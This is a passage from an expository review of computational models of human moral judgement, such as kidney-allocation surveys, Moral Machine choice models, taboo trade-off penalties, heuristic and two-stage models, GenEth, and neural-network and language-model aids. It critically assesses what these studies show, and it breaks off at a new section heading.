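To test the model, they took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people and treated each sample as one group. They then fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They also tested three simpler models. The first gave everybody the same weight for each character. The second gave everybody the same weights for the 18 abstract features. The third fitted 18 weights to each person's eight answers without using anyone else's.

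Kim and colleagues present the held-out accuracies in a graph, without stating percentages. Accuracy improved as the samples grew for every model except the last, which could not use one person's answers to learn about another. They attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over that model to the group information, and its advantage over the model with shared abstract weights to letting people differ. This is good evidence that pooling helps when each person gives few answers. But all four models add up weights, so comparing them could not show whether people make judgements that way.

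Kim and colleagues also checked the model against response times, using 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American visitors. People took longer when the model's predicted probability was closer to 50%, which Kim and colleagues take as support for the model as an account of how people resolve dilemmas. The result agrees with the response times in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney survey, but any other model that identified the same dilemmas as close would also pass this test.

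Kim and colleagues chose the 18 abstract features themselves and suggest that later models could learn them from data. They tested the model only on the Moral Machine and hoped that weights learned there would carry over to other kinds of dilemma. But a weight on "old" learned from a game about car crashes may not describe how much the same person would consider age when allocating kidneys.

### When a readable weight misleads

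A weight is hard to interpret when features vary together. Suppose that in a hospital's records, patients who would gain more years from a transplant can nearly always work longer hours too. A model that puts all the weight on years will predict the hospital's decisions about as well as one that puts it all on work. Chance patterns in the sample may determine which weight is larger, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the hospital favours productive workers. Researchers can avoid this problem in a survey by varying the features independently, but they cannot do that with records of real decisions.

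Even when features vary independently, leaving one out of the model can shrink the estimated weights on the others. Suppose a participant gives dependents a weight of 1, and so would choose a patient with one extra dependent 73% of the time if all else were equal. The participant also sees the patients' criminal records, which add 2 to the utility of one patient or the other at random, but the researchers leave this feature out of the model. The participant will then choose the patient with the extra dependent 95% of the time in half the pairs and 27% in the other half. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a weight of only 0.45. The weights on other features would shrink by similar amounts, so their exchange rates would change less than the weights themselves.

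A weighted sum also gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are. Someone might give each dependent a weight of 1.2 if the patient would live at least another decade, but ignore dependents otherwise, because the patient would not live to raise them. If half the survey's comparisons fall into each category, the fitted weight will be about 0.55, which is wrong for both. Researchers can add a separate weight for each combination of two features, but 18 features form 153 pairs, and few people will answer enough questions to estimate all the weights.

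Such combinations matter because moral dilemmas usually involve several considerations. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) argue in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* that standard experiments often identify principles that influence moral judgement but fail to predict what people do when those principles conflict. For example, knowing that people favour the young and favour pedestrians who cross legally is not enough to predict whether they will favour a child who crosses on a red light.

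### Considerations people refuse to trade

In a weighted sum, enough of one thing can always make up for a loss of another. This may be reasonable when people choose between train tickets, but many people object to exchanging lives for money at any price. If someone always saves the most lives regardless of cost, the best-fitting weight on lives may be very large or the weight on cost close to zero, and in either case the exchange rate between them means little.

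Smeele and colleagues reviewed 277 studies of moral decisions and choice models, and concluded that conventional linear models are poorly suited to moral choices. One reason they give is that the underlying theory assumes people pursue their own interests and those of people close to them. This objection applies more to the theory than to the formula, since the points in a kidney survey need not represent any benefit to the participant. They also argue that people facing moral choices often rely on emotions or rules of thumb. This is a more serious problem for linear models, because people who choose this way may not add up considerations at all. Even so, every health survey in their review that asked people to make hypothetical choices used a linear model, and only one added a term for trades that people find morally objectionable.

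That term comes from research on *taboo trade-offs*, in which someone gives up something they regard as sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. Giving up money to save a life is not taboo. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, give the example of a person who would spend an hour travelling to see a friend and would pay €20 to avoid an hour's travel. If the friend offered to come over instead for €20, the person should at least consider it, but most people would be offended.

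To represent this aversion, Chorus and colleagues add a penalty to the weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + τI

I equals 1 if choosing the option means trading something sacred for an ordinary gain, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative if people dislike such trades.

They asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 versions of a national transport scheme, which would raise or lower car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. They first tried to estimate a separate penalty for each of the four possible taboo trades, such as accepting more deaths in exchange for lower tax. The method had worked on 9,600 simulated choices, though the estimates were highly correlated. The 1,584 real choices were too few to tell the penalties apart.

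A single penalty for any taboo trade was estimated at −0.44, almost as large as the effect of 20 extra minutes of daily travel. The evidence for it was weak, since it passed a one-sided significance test at the 5% level but narrowly failed a two-sided one. Adding the penalty hardly changed the overall fit, but for schemes that involved a taboo trade, the average error in predicted support fell from 3.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Without the penalty, the weights on injuries and deaths were about 10% larger because they partly reflected the aversion to taboo trades.

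The distortion was much larger in a study of health insurance. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, asked 708 people in the Netherlands to choose between policies that changed monthly premiums and the number of patients who died for lack of cover. They fitted the choices with and without penalties:

| | Standard model | Model with penalties |
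|---|---|---|
| Weight per 1,000 extra deaths | −0.040 | −0.027 |
| Weight per extra euro of monthly premium | −0.020 | −0.047 |
| Implied value of saving 1,000 lives | €1.98 a month | €0.57 a month |

The standard model's weight on deaths combines how much people minded the deaths with how much they minded accepting them in exchange for lower premiums. The model with penalties separates the two, and its estimates imply that people would pay about €20 a month to avoid a policy that cut premiums but led to more deaths. If the model with penalties is right, a government using the standard model would conclude that people would pay three and a half times as much for each additional life saved as they actually would.

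That is not certain, because Smeele and colleagues did not test whether the penalties improved predictions of new choices. On a measure of fit where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the standard model scored 0.03 and the one with penalties scored 0.04. Dividing the respondents into three groups with different weights raised the score to 0.21. The implied value of saving 1,000 lives then ranged from €0.17 a month in one group to €2.98 in another, so neither figure in the table describes people in general.

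The aversion also depends on the topic. In a second survey, Smeele and colleagues asked 691 people about raising premiums to make more donated organs fit for transplant. They found no significant penalty overall, and only weak evidence of one in the smallest of four groups. In both surveys, they set the penalty to zero for any group that seemed to like taboo trades, because such a result contradicted the theory. The group results could therefore support the theory more easily than count against it.

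Other choice modellers have changed more than one term. Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Models of moral decision making*, point out that their field originally designed its models for consumers seeking the best option within a budget, rather than people trying to do what is right. They describe "quantum choice models", which borrow mathematics from quantum theory to represent how people's perspectives shift when they face a taboo trade-off. *Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models* adds that people may hide their preferences to avoid being judged. If survey participants do this, the weights will describe how they want to appear.

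Even with a penalty, a weighted sum still puts a price on lives. A model of someone who would never accept more deaths to save money, however much, needs a different structure. For example, it might compare the number of deaths first and consider the premium only if the deaths were equal. Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that such models may describe some people better, but warn that they often make strong assumptions of their own and can go wrong when features interact in complicated ways.

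## Models built from people's rules of thumb

A weighted sum uses every feature of every option, but people choosing between patients often don't. They may ignore a feature, count it only above a certain level, or decide on one feature alone. A *rule of thumb*, which psychologists call a heuristic, is a simple decision procedure that ignores part of the information. Some researchers now build models from such rules, hoping to match how people decide as well as what they choose.

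### How people explained their choices

In 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. The participants imagined that they had joined a hospital committee writing new allocation rules. They discussed which features should count, then thought aloud while choosing between patients in three pairs. For the first pair, the interviewers set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two pairs came from a survey by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers to those pairs. The interviewees also disagreed about them, splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

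Ten participants used thresholds or treated features in other non-linear ways. Three cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others considered waiting time only if it was at least about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Background information in a survey can therefore affect where people set their thresholds.

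Participants also ignored features on which the two patients were close. One disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and chose by life expectancy. Another looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were similar. When the choice was hard, eight people gave a single feature as their reason, while four awarded points to each patient. Two people who each relied on one feature disagreed about the same pair because one looked at years gained and the other at time on the waiting list. For some participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

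Any fixed model would fit some of the interviews poorly, because four participants changed their minds partway through about whether a feature was relevant, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. Thirteen thought that AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One participant worried that an AI would not share their thought process and so might rank patients differently.

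In interviews, Keswani and colleagues described five ways of deciding and asked participants how well each matched their own. Most chose the one where they give each feature a priority weight and then add or compare the weights. A series of if–then statements came second. However, participants could say only which features mattered more, not by how much, and many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The most natural reading is that many people weigh features, but simplify them first.

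People's accounts of their own thinking can also be wrong. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which participants chose between options with several attributes, such as homes or films, and reported how they had chosen. The researchers then compared these reports with the process that best explained the choices. The reports were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, though accuracy varied a lot between people. This gives some reason to trust the interviews, but people may be less frank about moral choices than about films, and three pairs are too few to check an interviewee's account against their behaviour.

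### Where rules and sums disagree

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) contrasts the weighted sum with two classic rules of thumb. In *tallying*, a person chooses the option that does better on more features. In *Take The Best*, a person checks the features one at a time and decides based on the first one that differs between the options. Psychologists usually order the features by how reliably they point to the right answer. Moral choices have no agreed right answers, so the order has to reflect importance.

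Two new patients show the difference, using the same invented weights as before (0.9 for each decade of life gained, 0.6 for each dependent and −0.2 for each daily drink):

| Feature | Patient C | Patient D | Points for C | Points for D | Better patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of life gained | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | C |
| Dependents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | D |
| Daily drinks | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | D |
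| Result | | | 1.4 | 0.6 | D, by 2 to 1 |

Someone who adds up the points will choose C with a probability of about 69% under the standard formula. Someone who tallies will choose D. If C stood to gain five decades instead of two, C's total would rise to 4.1, but the tally would still be 2 to 1 for D. Someone who uses Take The Best will choose C if they rank decades first and D if they rank dependents first.

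Thresholds cause errors that are harder to spot. Suppose a person gives a patient one point for having dependents, however many there are. Researchers show this person pairs of patients with zero, one or two dependents, using each possible pairing equally often, and fit a weighted sum to the choices. The best weight is about 0.5 per dependent. The model then predicts that the person will favour a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 62% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. It also predicts 62% for two dependents over one, although the person is indifferent. For a patient with six dependents, a number not included in the survey, the model would give three points and the person would give one. A model that misrepresents how a person decides may therefore predict survey answers fairly well but do much worse on new kinds of patients.

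### Editing first, then comparing

Cousins and colleagues designed a readable model that can represent many of these habits. It has two stages. In the first, an *editing rule* for each feature converts the recorded value into points. For someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents, the values 0, 1 and 2 might become 0, 1 and 1. A feature that the person ignores becomes 0 throughout, and years of life might earn many points at first and fewer later. In the second stage, a fixed rule compares the edited patients. One version of the model adds up each patient's points:

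S = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + h₃(x₃) + …

Here x₁ is the value of the first feature and h₁ is its editing rule. The difference between two patients' totals gives the probability of each choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which every editing rule is a straight line, h(x) = wx. A graph of each rule shows where it jumps, levels off or stays at zero.

Cousins and colleagues also derive this structure from axioms, which are conditions that they think an ideal way of choosing between two options would satisfy:

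1. Changing the order in which the patients appear does not change the choice.
2. The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be another patient against whom the first would win with exactly that probability.
4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

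The first three axioms imply that every patient has a single score, and that the chance of one patient beating another is some S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. With the Bradley–Terry model's curve, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The fourth axiom splits the score into a separate part for each feature, but none of the four axioms requires these parts to be linear.

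The fourth axiom rules out people for whom one feature changes the meaning of another. Cousins and colleagues therefore offer a weaker alternative, which exempts a few chosen features that set the context. The score becomes:

S = h₁(x₁ | c) + h₂(x₂ | c) + …

The letter c stands for the value of the context feature. If c is the number of dependents, years of life can have one editing rule for patients with no dependents and another for patients with two. Using separate rules means there are more graphs to read and more rules to estimate from the same answers.

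Some rules that people reported still don't fit, such as that of the interviewee who looked at dependents only when the years of life were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient E would gain 10 years and has two dependents, F would gain 14 and has one, and G would gain 18 and has none. This person chooses E over F and F over G because of the dependents, but G over E because of the eight extra years. No set of scores can produce this circle of preferences, since E would need a higher score than F, F than G, and G than E. Tallying can also produce such circles. Cousins and colleagues accept that people break their axioms, and ask whether a model that excludes such lapses matches the process people use or an idealised version of it. The idealised version might be preferable in a tool meant to remind a surgeon of a considered view, but it would be wrong as an account of what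 the surgeon does.

### What the model predicted

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on Boerstler and colleagues' survey. They removed the repeated scenarios and any session in which a participant failed an attention check. This left 15 people in Study One, with about 383 answers each, and 40 in Study Two, with about 330. They fitted a separate model to each person using 70% of the answers, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules of thumb from the interviews, and collected 1,000 choices from each. The average held-out accuracies were:

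| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

On data from real people, the two-stage model was as accurate as logistic regression in one study and one percentage point more accurate in the other. Accuracy typically varied by five or six points from person to person. The model's advantage on real data is therefore mostly in what readers can learn from it, rather than in its accuracy. The random forests scored lower than those of Boerstler and colleagues, but the two teams prepared the data differently, so the scores aren't comparable.

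The four-point gain on simulated choices is larger, but Cousins and colleagues built the simulated people from thresholds and similar habits that suit their model. The exception was a simulated person who only tallied, for whom the two-stage model did no better than its rivals, probably because tallying compares the two patients on each feature before awarding a point, whereas the editing rules score each patient separately.

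The two-stage model predicted 78% of the held-out choices of P4, a Study One participant, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. Both the two-stage model and logistic regression gave most importance to dependents and drinking and almost none to past crimes. But only the two-stage model's graphs showed all three of these patterns: going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two; decades of life counted only if the patient had no dependents; and, for some numbers of dependents, P4 seemed to apply thresholds to decades of life and to drinking. A hospital that read only the logistic weights would have thought that P4 gave every patient some credit for extra decades of life.

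The researchers' choices also limit what the graphs can show. Cousins and colleagues required every editing rule to move in one direction, so that more of a feature either always helped a patient or always hurt them. This seems reasonable for years gained, but it means the graph could not show that someone preferred patients of normal weight to both underweight and obese ones. The model for each real participant could also have only one context feature.

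Decision trees are another way to show thresholds, and they also show the order in which features matter. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has any dependents, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. P4's tree showed that the first dependent counted most and that decades mattered only when a patient had no dependents, both of which logistic regression missed. But trees handle trade-offs badly. To represent a steady trade-off between years and drinks, a tree must break it into many small steps and learn each from a fraction of the data. This may explain why trees had the lowest accuracy in the table. Large trees are also hard to read, and Cousins and colleagues printed only the first three layers of P4's.

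Keswani and colleagues add that a purely rule-based model might need impractically many rules to cover every moral situation. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by using a weighted sum when the rules don't settle a case.

### Whether the model matches the reasoning

Nobody asked P4 how they chose, and the thresholds in the graphs are the ones that best fit P4's answers within the kind of model that Cousins and colleagues allowed. A different process could have produced almost the same answers, and the two-point lead over logistic regression is too small to rule that out. Keswani and colleagues point out that being interpretable does not by itself make a model match human decision-making.

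The simulated decision-makers provide better evidence, because their real rules are known. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, one to each patient with any dependents and one to each patient who had waited more than six years, with some random variation added. The two-stage model's graphs rose at one dependent and after six years of waiting, as they should have. The weights of a logistic regression could not show either step. The method can therefore find thresholds where they exist, but this does not establish that P4 used any.

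Accurately predicting a person's answers on an ordinary survey is weak evidence that a model follows the same process as the person. If two models each predict 90% of the answers, they can disagree on at most 20% of the questions, and some of those will be close calls on which the person wavers. A stronger test would use pairs such as C and D, where adding and tallying lead to different choices, and would ask people to explain their choices, as Morris and colleagues did. Cousins and colleagues have not yet studied whether users understand and trust the models, but they call for such studies.

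Even the right editing rules may leave out part of the experience of choosing. A prediction near 50% could mean that a person doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney, or that they see strong reasons for choosing each one. One interviewee chose the patient with a dependent but said they wouldn't sleep well afterwards. Flanigan and Si show that standard models based on score differences treat both states as random variation between decisive answers. In their simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

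### Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

Some older programs learned readable rules from experts instead of the public. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that turned ethicists' verdicts on a few cases into a general rule. In one example, a car's automatic system must decide whether to take control from the driver. An ethicist scores both actions on duties such as staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and says which action is better. The program then uses the differences between the scores.

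In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Leaving the driver in control is the better action, and it scores 2 higher on autonomy than taking control and the same on everything else. In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason. Taking control is better here, and it scores 2 higher on staying in lane but 2 lower on autonomy.

The program starts with a rule so general that every action counts as better than every other. It then raises the minimum score differences until the rule no longer supports any verdict that the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes a verdict that the ethicist accepted, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. After these two cases, one action counts as better than another if either of these holds:

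- it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane
- it scores no more than 1 lower on staying in lane and no more than 1 lower on autonomy

After six cases, the rule had five clauses. Anderson and Anderson value being able to trace each clause back to the cases behind it. A weight estimated from hundreds of answers can't be traced this way. Someone who dislikes a clause can find the verdict that led to it and challenge the ethicist about it.

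A reader can also find gaps in the rule. Under one of its five clauses, an action is preferable if it is better at staying in lane, and under another, if it is better at preventing imminent harm to people. So if a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would keep the car in the lane, each action counts as better than the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases to refine the rule.

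Anderson and Anderson chose clauses over weights partly because they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture some relationships between duties. The six driving cases don't require clauses, because a weighted sum gives the ethicist's verdict in all of them when staying in lane and preventing harm to people each have a weight of 2 and the other three duties each have a weight of 1. Anderson and Anderson also claim that a decision tree learned from the same cases covers fewer new ones and is less clear, but they give no figures.

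In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four areas, including medication reminders and search and rescue. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and there was no question on which most of them disagreed with it. But the program had learned from 60% of these cases, so the 88% is not held-out accuracy. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed every time, while the other four agreed about 85% of the time. The test compares only verdicts, so it cannot show whether ethicists reason with anything like the program's clauses.

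Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They cite evidence that professionals' intuitions differ little from ordinary people's, and that morally irrelevant details can sway intuitions. They add that the method doesn't help when ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions in such cases, but Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to act anyway, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

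Hooker and Kim also object to the scores. If a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison, they argue, the program could forbid this only by scoring the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. This is a good objection to a weighted sum, but it is less convincing against GenEth, whose clauses set minimum levels instead of adding up scores. A clause could exclude the plan however many shareholders gained, if an ethicist had supplied a case from which the program could learn that clause. But an ethicist must still decide whether overriding someone's wishes scores −1 or −2, and a reader of the finished clauses cannot see the reasons for that decision.

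## Using a neural network to find what a readable model misses

A neural network, which combines the recorded details of a choice through layers of adjustable numbers, can pick up patterns that the designers of a readable model never thought to include. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, use a network to improve a readable model, which is the one they keep. "Regret" here means the errors that the readable model could have avoided. The procedure has six steps:

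1. Collect a very large set of choices.
2. Train a neural network to predict them.
3. Fit a readable model to the same choices.
4. List the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
5. Work out what these cases have in common that the readable model leaves out.
6. Add it as a feature, refit the model and return to step 4, until the two models predict about equally well.

### Why the raw answers are a poor guide

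The readable model's largest errors in predicting people's answers are often due to chance, so looking at those errors without the network is an unreliable way to find what the model misses.

In an invented example, ten people judge each of several thousand pairs of kidney patients. The readable model gives points for each dependent but misses that people care especially whether a patient has any dependents at all. Three of the pairs look like this, with percentages for choosing Patient A:

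| Pair | Dependents (A, B) | Ten people's answers | Readable model | Network | Model's distance from answers | Model's distance from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 90% | 58% | 61% | 32 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 80% | 60% | 77% | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 70% | 62% | 79% | 8 | 17 |

A researcher who went by the answers would start with Pair 1 and look for an explanation that may not exist. If 60% of people favour A, at least nine of ten respondents will choose A by chance in about 46 of every 1,000 such pairs. The network has learned from thousands of similar pairs, so ten unusual answers barely affect its prediction. Its predictions would instead lead the researcher to start with Pairs 2 and 3, where only one patient has dependents.

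Agrawal and colleagues also make the argument mathematically. For each case, let f be the answer people would give on average, and y the recorded answer, which is f plus random noise with variance σ². Let g be the readable model's prediction and n the network's. Then, averaging over all cases:

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

average of (n − g)² = average of (f − g)² + 2 × average of (f − g)(n − f) + average of (n − f)²

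Researchers want to find f − g, the readable model's true error. In the first equation, noise obscures this error. In the second, the extra terms depend on the network's own error, n − f, which shrinks as the network learns from more choices. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network becomes the better guide to f − g once these terms sum to less than σ².

That condition is not quite enough, because a network that just copied the readable model would meet it without showing what that model misses. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues rely on the network once it predicts choices better than the readable model does.

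### The Moral Machine case study

Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car threatened two groups of pedestrians. Their starting model was a sum with 22 weights: one for each of the 20 characters, one for having to swerve and one for crossing illegally. The neural network received the same information but had over 3,000 adjustable numbers. Both models learned from about 80% of the dilemmas and predicted the choices in the rest.

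The readable starting model's largest error against the raw data came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 visitors let the four people die. The readable model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% of visitors let the people die. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this result to noise, but chance could hardly shift 649 independent answers that far. A recording fault, or someone submitting the same answer repeatedly, seems more likely. The network's similar prediction showed that the readable model did not need correcting here.

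The largest disagreements with the network were more informative. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in their earlier conference paper, which used a slightly smaller dataset. The car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally. About 78% of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the readable model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Similar dilemmas filled the top of the list of disagreements, so the researchers added a feature for any dilemma that required choosing between humans and animals. Further down the list, they found a group of dilemmas between old and young people.

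These were two of the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had used to generate dilemmas, and the researchers added all six. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of the contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's direction. Held-out accuracy rose as follows:

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Characters only | 71.9% |
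| Characters, swerving and illegal crossing (starting model) | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues estimate that no model could exceed 80.4% if it made the same prediction for every visitor. That estimate is probably too high, since they calculated it from the same answers the models were meant to predict. The gain of 1.2 points is small because the starting model already handled most dilemmas well, but its errors on some kinds of dilemma were large. The result supports Rudin's claim that readable models can match opaque ones on structured data.

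The researchers also had a program choose the features. It started with 1,562, including combinations of two or three of the original ones, and repeatedly discarded those whose weights might be zero. The remaining 181 gave an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly lower than the accuracy with the six contrasts added by hand. Combinations of at most three features cannot express "humans against animals", which depends on every character in the dilemma.

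It is less clear that visitors used the six contrasts as principles. Agrawal and colleagues take it as a sign that people noticed the contrasts themselves that visitors were never told about them. But the designers built the dilemmas around these contrasts, so the new features may partly correct for some other mistake in the model, such as counting five lives as exactly five times as important as one.

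The improved model is also harder to read because few of its 211 weights mean much alone. The preference for humans appears in a separate weight of 1.034, with another 0.828 if the car is heading for the humans and further adjustments for the crossing signal. Someone who read only the weights for a dog (0.333) and a man (0.339) would therefore wrongly conclude that visitors valued them about equally. A person can still work through the sum by hand.

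### Three patterns and their tests

Patterns found by searching a dataset may exist only in that dataset, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments, registering their predictions in advance. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed each person 28 dilemmas.

They call one pattern *criminal dehumanisation*. After they added the preference for humans over animals, the model made large errors on dilemmas that set criminals against animals, so they had to add a separate feature for these dilemmas. In the new experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a human. Participants saved a criminal 63–78% of the time, depending on the crossing signal and the car's direction, and a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man 79–91% of the time. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.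 However, a weighted sum that gave criminals a low weight would predict the same result, so the evidence that people deny criminals a protection they give to other humans comes from the Moral Machine model and depends on that model having the right form.

*Age of responsibility* concerns children who cross illegally. When the car was heading for a girl who was crossing illegally, 66% of Moral Machine visitors saved her over an old woman, but only 53% did so when each had a woman with her. There was almost no such difference when the girl was crossing legally. In a weighted sum, adding the same woman to both groups should change nothing. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who may not know they are doing wrong, but hold an adult responsible.

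They report that the new experiment largely confirmed this. They found a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where they had predicted one, and in only one of the eight where they had not. But a table in the preprint's supplement, as labelled, shows the opposite effect. Participants saved illegally crossing children *more* often when an adult was with them (81% versus 73% in one comparison). The column headings may have been swapped, but if they are correct, the experiment contradicts the explanation.

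The third pattern, *asymmetric responsibility*, appears when there is no crossing signal. Visitors treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path, whom they tended to favour, as halfway between crossing legally and crossing illegally, as one might expect. They treated a man or a large person almost as if they were crossing illegally. In the new experiment, participants saved an adult man in the car's path 14% of the time when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal versions. For an adult woman, the figures were 55% and 50%, not a significant difference. All eight comparisons came out as predicted. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they already want to save.

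The shape of the probability curve may explain part of this. Suppose crossing legally adds 1 to a pedestrian's utility and crossing illegally subtracts 1. If people save a man 14% of the time when there is no signal, they would save him 31% of the time when he crosses legally and 6% when he crosses illegally, an average of 18%. For the woman, whom people save 55% of the time without a signal, the average would be 54%. The percentages could therefore show some asymmetry even if people treated the signal the same way for both.

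### What the method needs

In Agrawal and colleagues' conference paper, the network outperformed the readable models only when it was trained on more than about 100,000 choices. The larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney studies analysed at most about 31,000. With so few choices, a network may disagree with a readable model simply because the network is wrong.

A person must also recognise what the listed cases have in common, and two researchers might see different patterns in the same list. Agrawal and colleagues consider this step an advantage, because a person can reject a feature that makes no psychological sense. They cite medical imaging models that had learned to recognise details specific to particular hospitals. But they could only add features to a weighted sum. If visitors were following rules of thumb, some of the 211 weights may just compensate for the model having the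 wrong form, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge.

The network also learns the biases of its sample. If most visitors shared a prejudice, the procedure would treat its absence from the readable model as an error, and the researchers would add it. This is useful for describing visitors' judgements, but it would be dangerous if a designer treated every added feature as a moral principle. The size of an effect can also vary between samples. Mechanical Turk participants saved the criminal over the dog 63–78% of the time, while Moral Machine visitors did so 37–56% of the time in the same dilemmas.

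### Language models as guides

A general model of human behaviour could remove the need for a huge new dataset. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built one called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained a Meta language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur also predicted behaviour well in several kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including one on moral decisions.

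Binz and colleagues then used Centaur in place of the specially trained network, in a study with fewer than 100 participants. People had judged which of two products was better after seeing which ones four experts of differing reliability approved. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, proposed that people counted the approvals and let the most reliable expert break ties. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of tallying, which counts approvals, and Take The Best, which follows the most reliable expert who favors one product over the other. The new model fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. It scored 71.7 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC),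 which measures poor fit and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the original rule.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, also automate the search for the pattern, which researchers usually do by what the paper calls the "method of staring". Their program sends the badly predicted choices and the readable model's code to a language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrites the code. After five rounds on the same product data, the rewritten models had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best scored 71.7. The best model was chosen from 30 runs, and AIC measures how well a model fits the choices it was fitted to, so the model still needs a test on new choices. Automating the search also means there is no researcher at that step who might have rejected a feature that made no sense.

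Product choices are an easier case than moral ones, because the experiment told participants how reliable each expert was and every question had a right answer. Centaur's training data also come mostly from Western, educated populations. If researchers used it to correct a model of moral judgements made by people from other populations, some disagreements between the two models might arise only because Centaur had learned from different people.

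Language models can also help when nobody has recorded the features yet, as with cover letters or written descriptions of moral dilemmas. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a method in which language models compare pairs of texts and give reasons, and a statistical model combines the reasons into a short list of features. In tests on artificial cover letters and on real data, this method recovered features significantly better than asking a language model for them directly. But because the reasons come from language models, they may differ from the considerations that influence people.

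*Morality is Contextual* (2025) applies a similar idea to moral scenarios. It uses a language model to extract features from each scenario, then fits a readable model with a weight for each feature. The readable model sorted scenarios into "moral contexts", which are groups learned from human data, with 82% accuracy, compared with 46% for logistic regression and 54% for another standard method. Because the task is sorting scenarios, this figure is not comparable with the 76.8% for Moral Machine choices. Anyone can inspect the weights, but they would not show whether the language model had misread a scenario.

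## Reading moral judgement inside neural networks and language models

Agrawal and colleagues used a neural network only to improve a readable model. Other researchers study the network itself to work out how it reaches its verdicts. The practical reason is that a language model can judge a situation described in ordinary sentences, whereas someone must turn those sentences into features before a weighted sum can be used.

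### A network small enough to inspect

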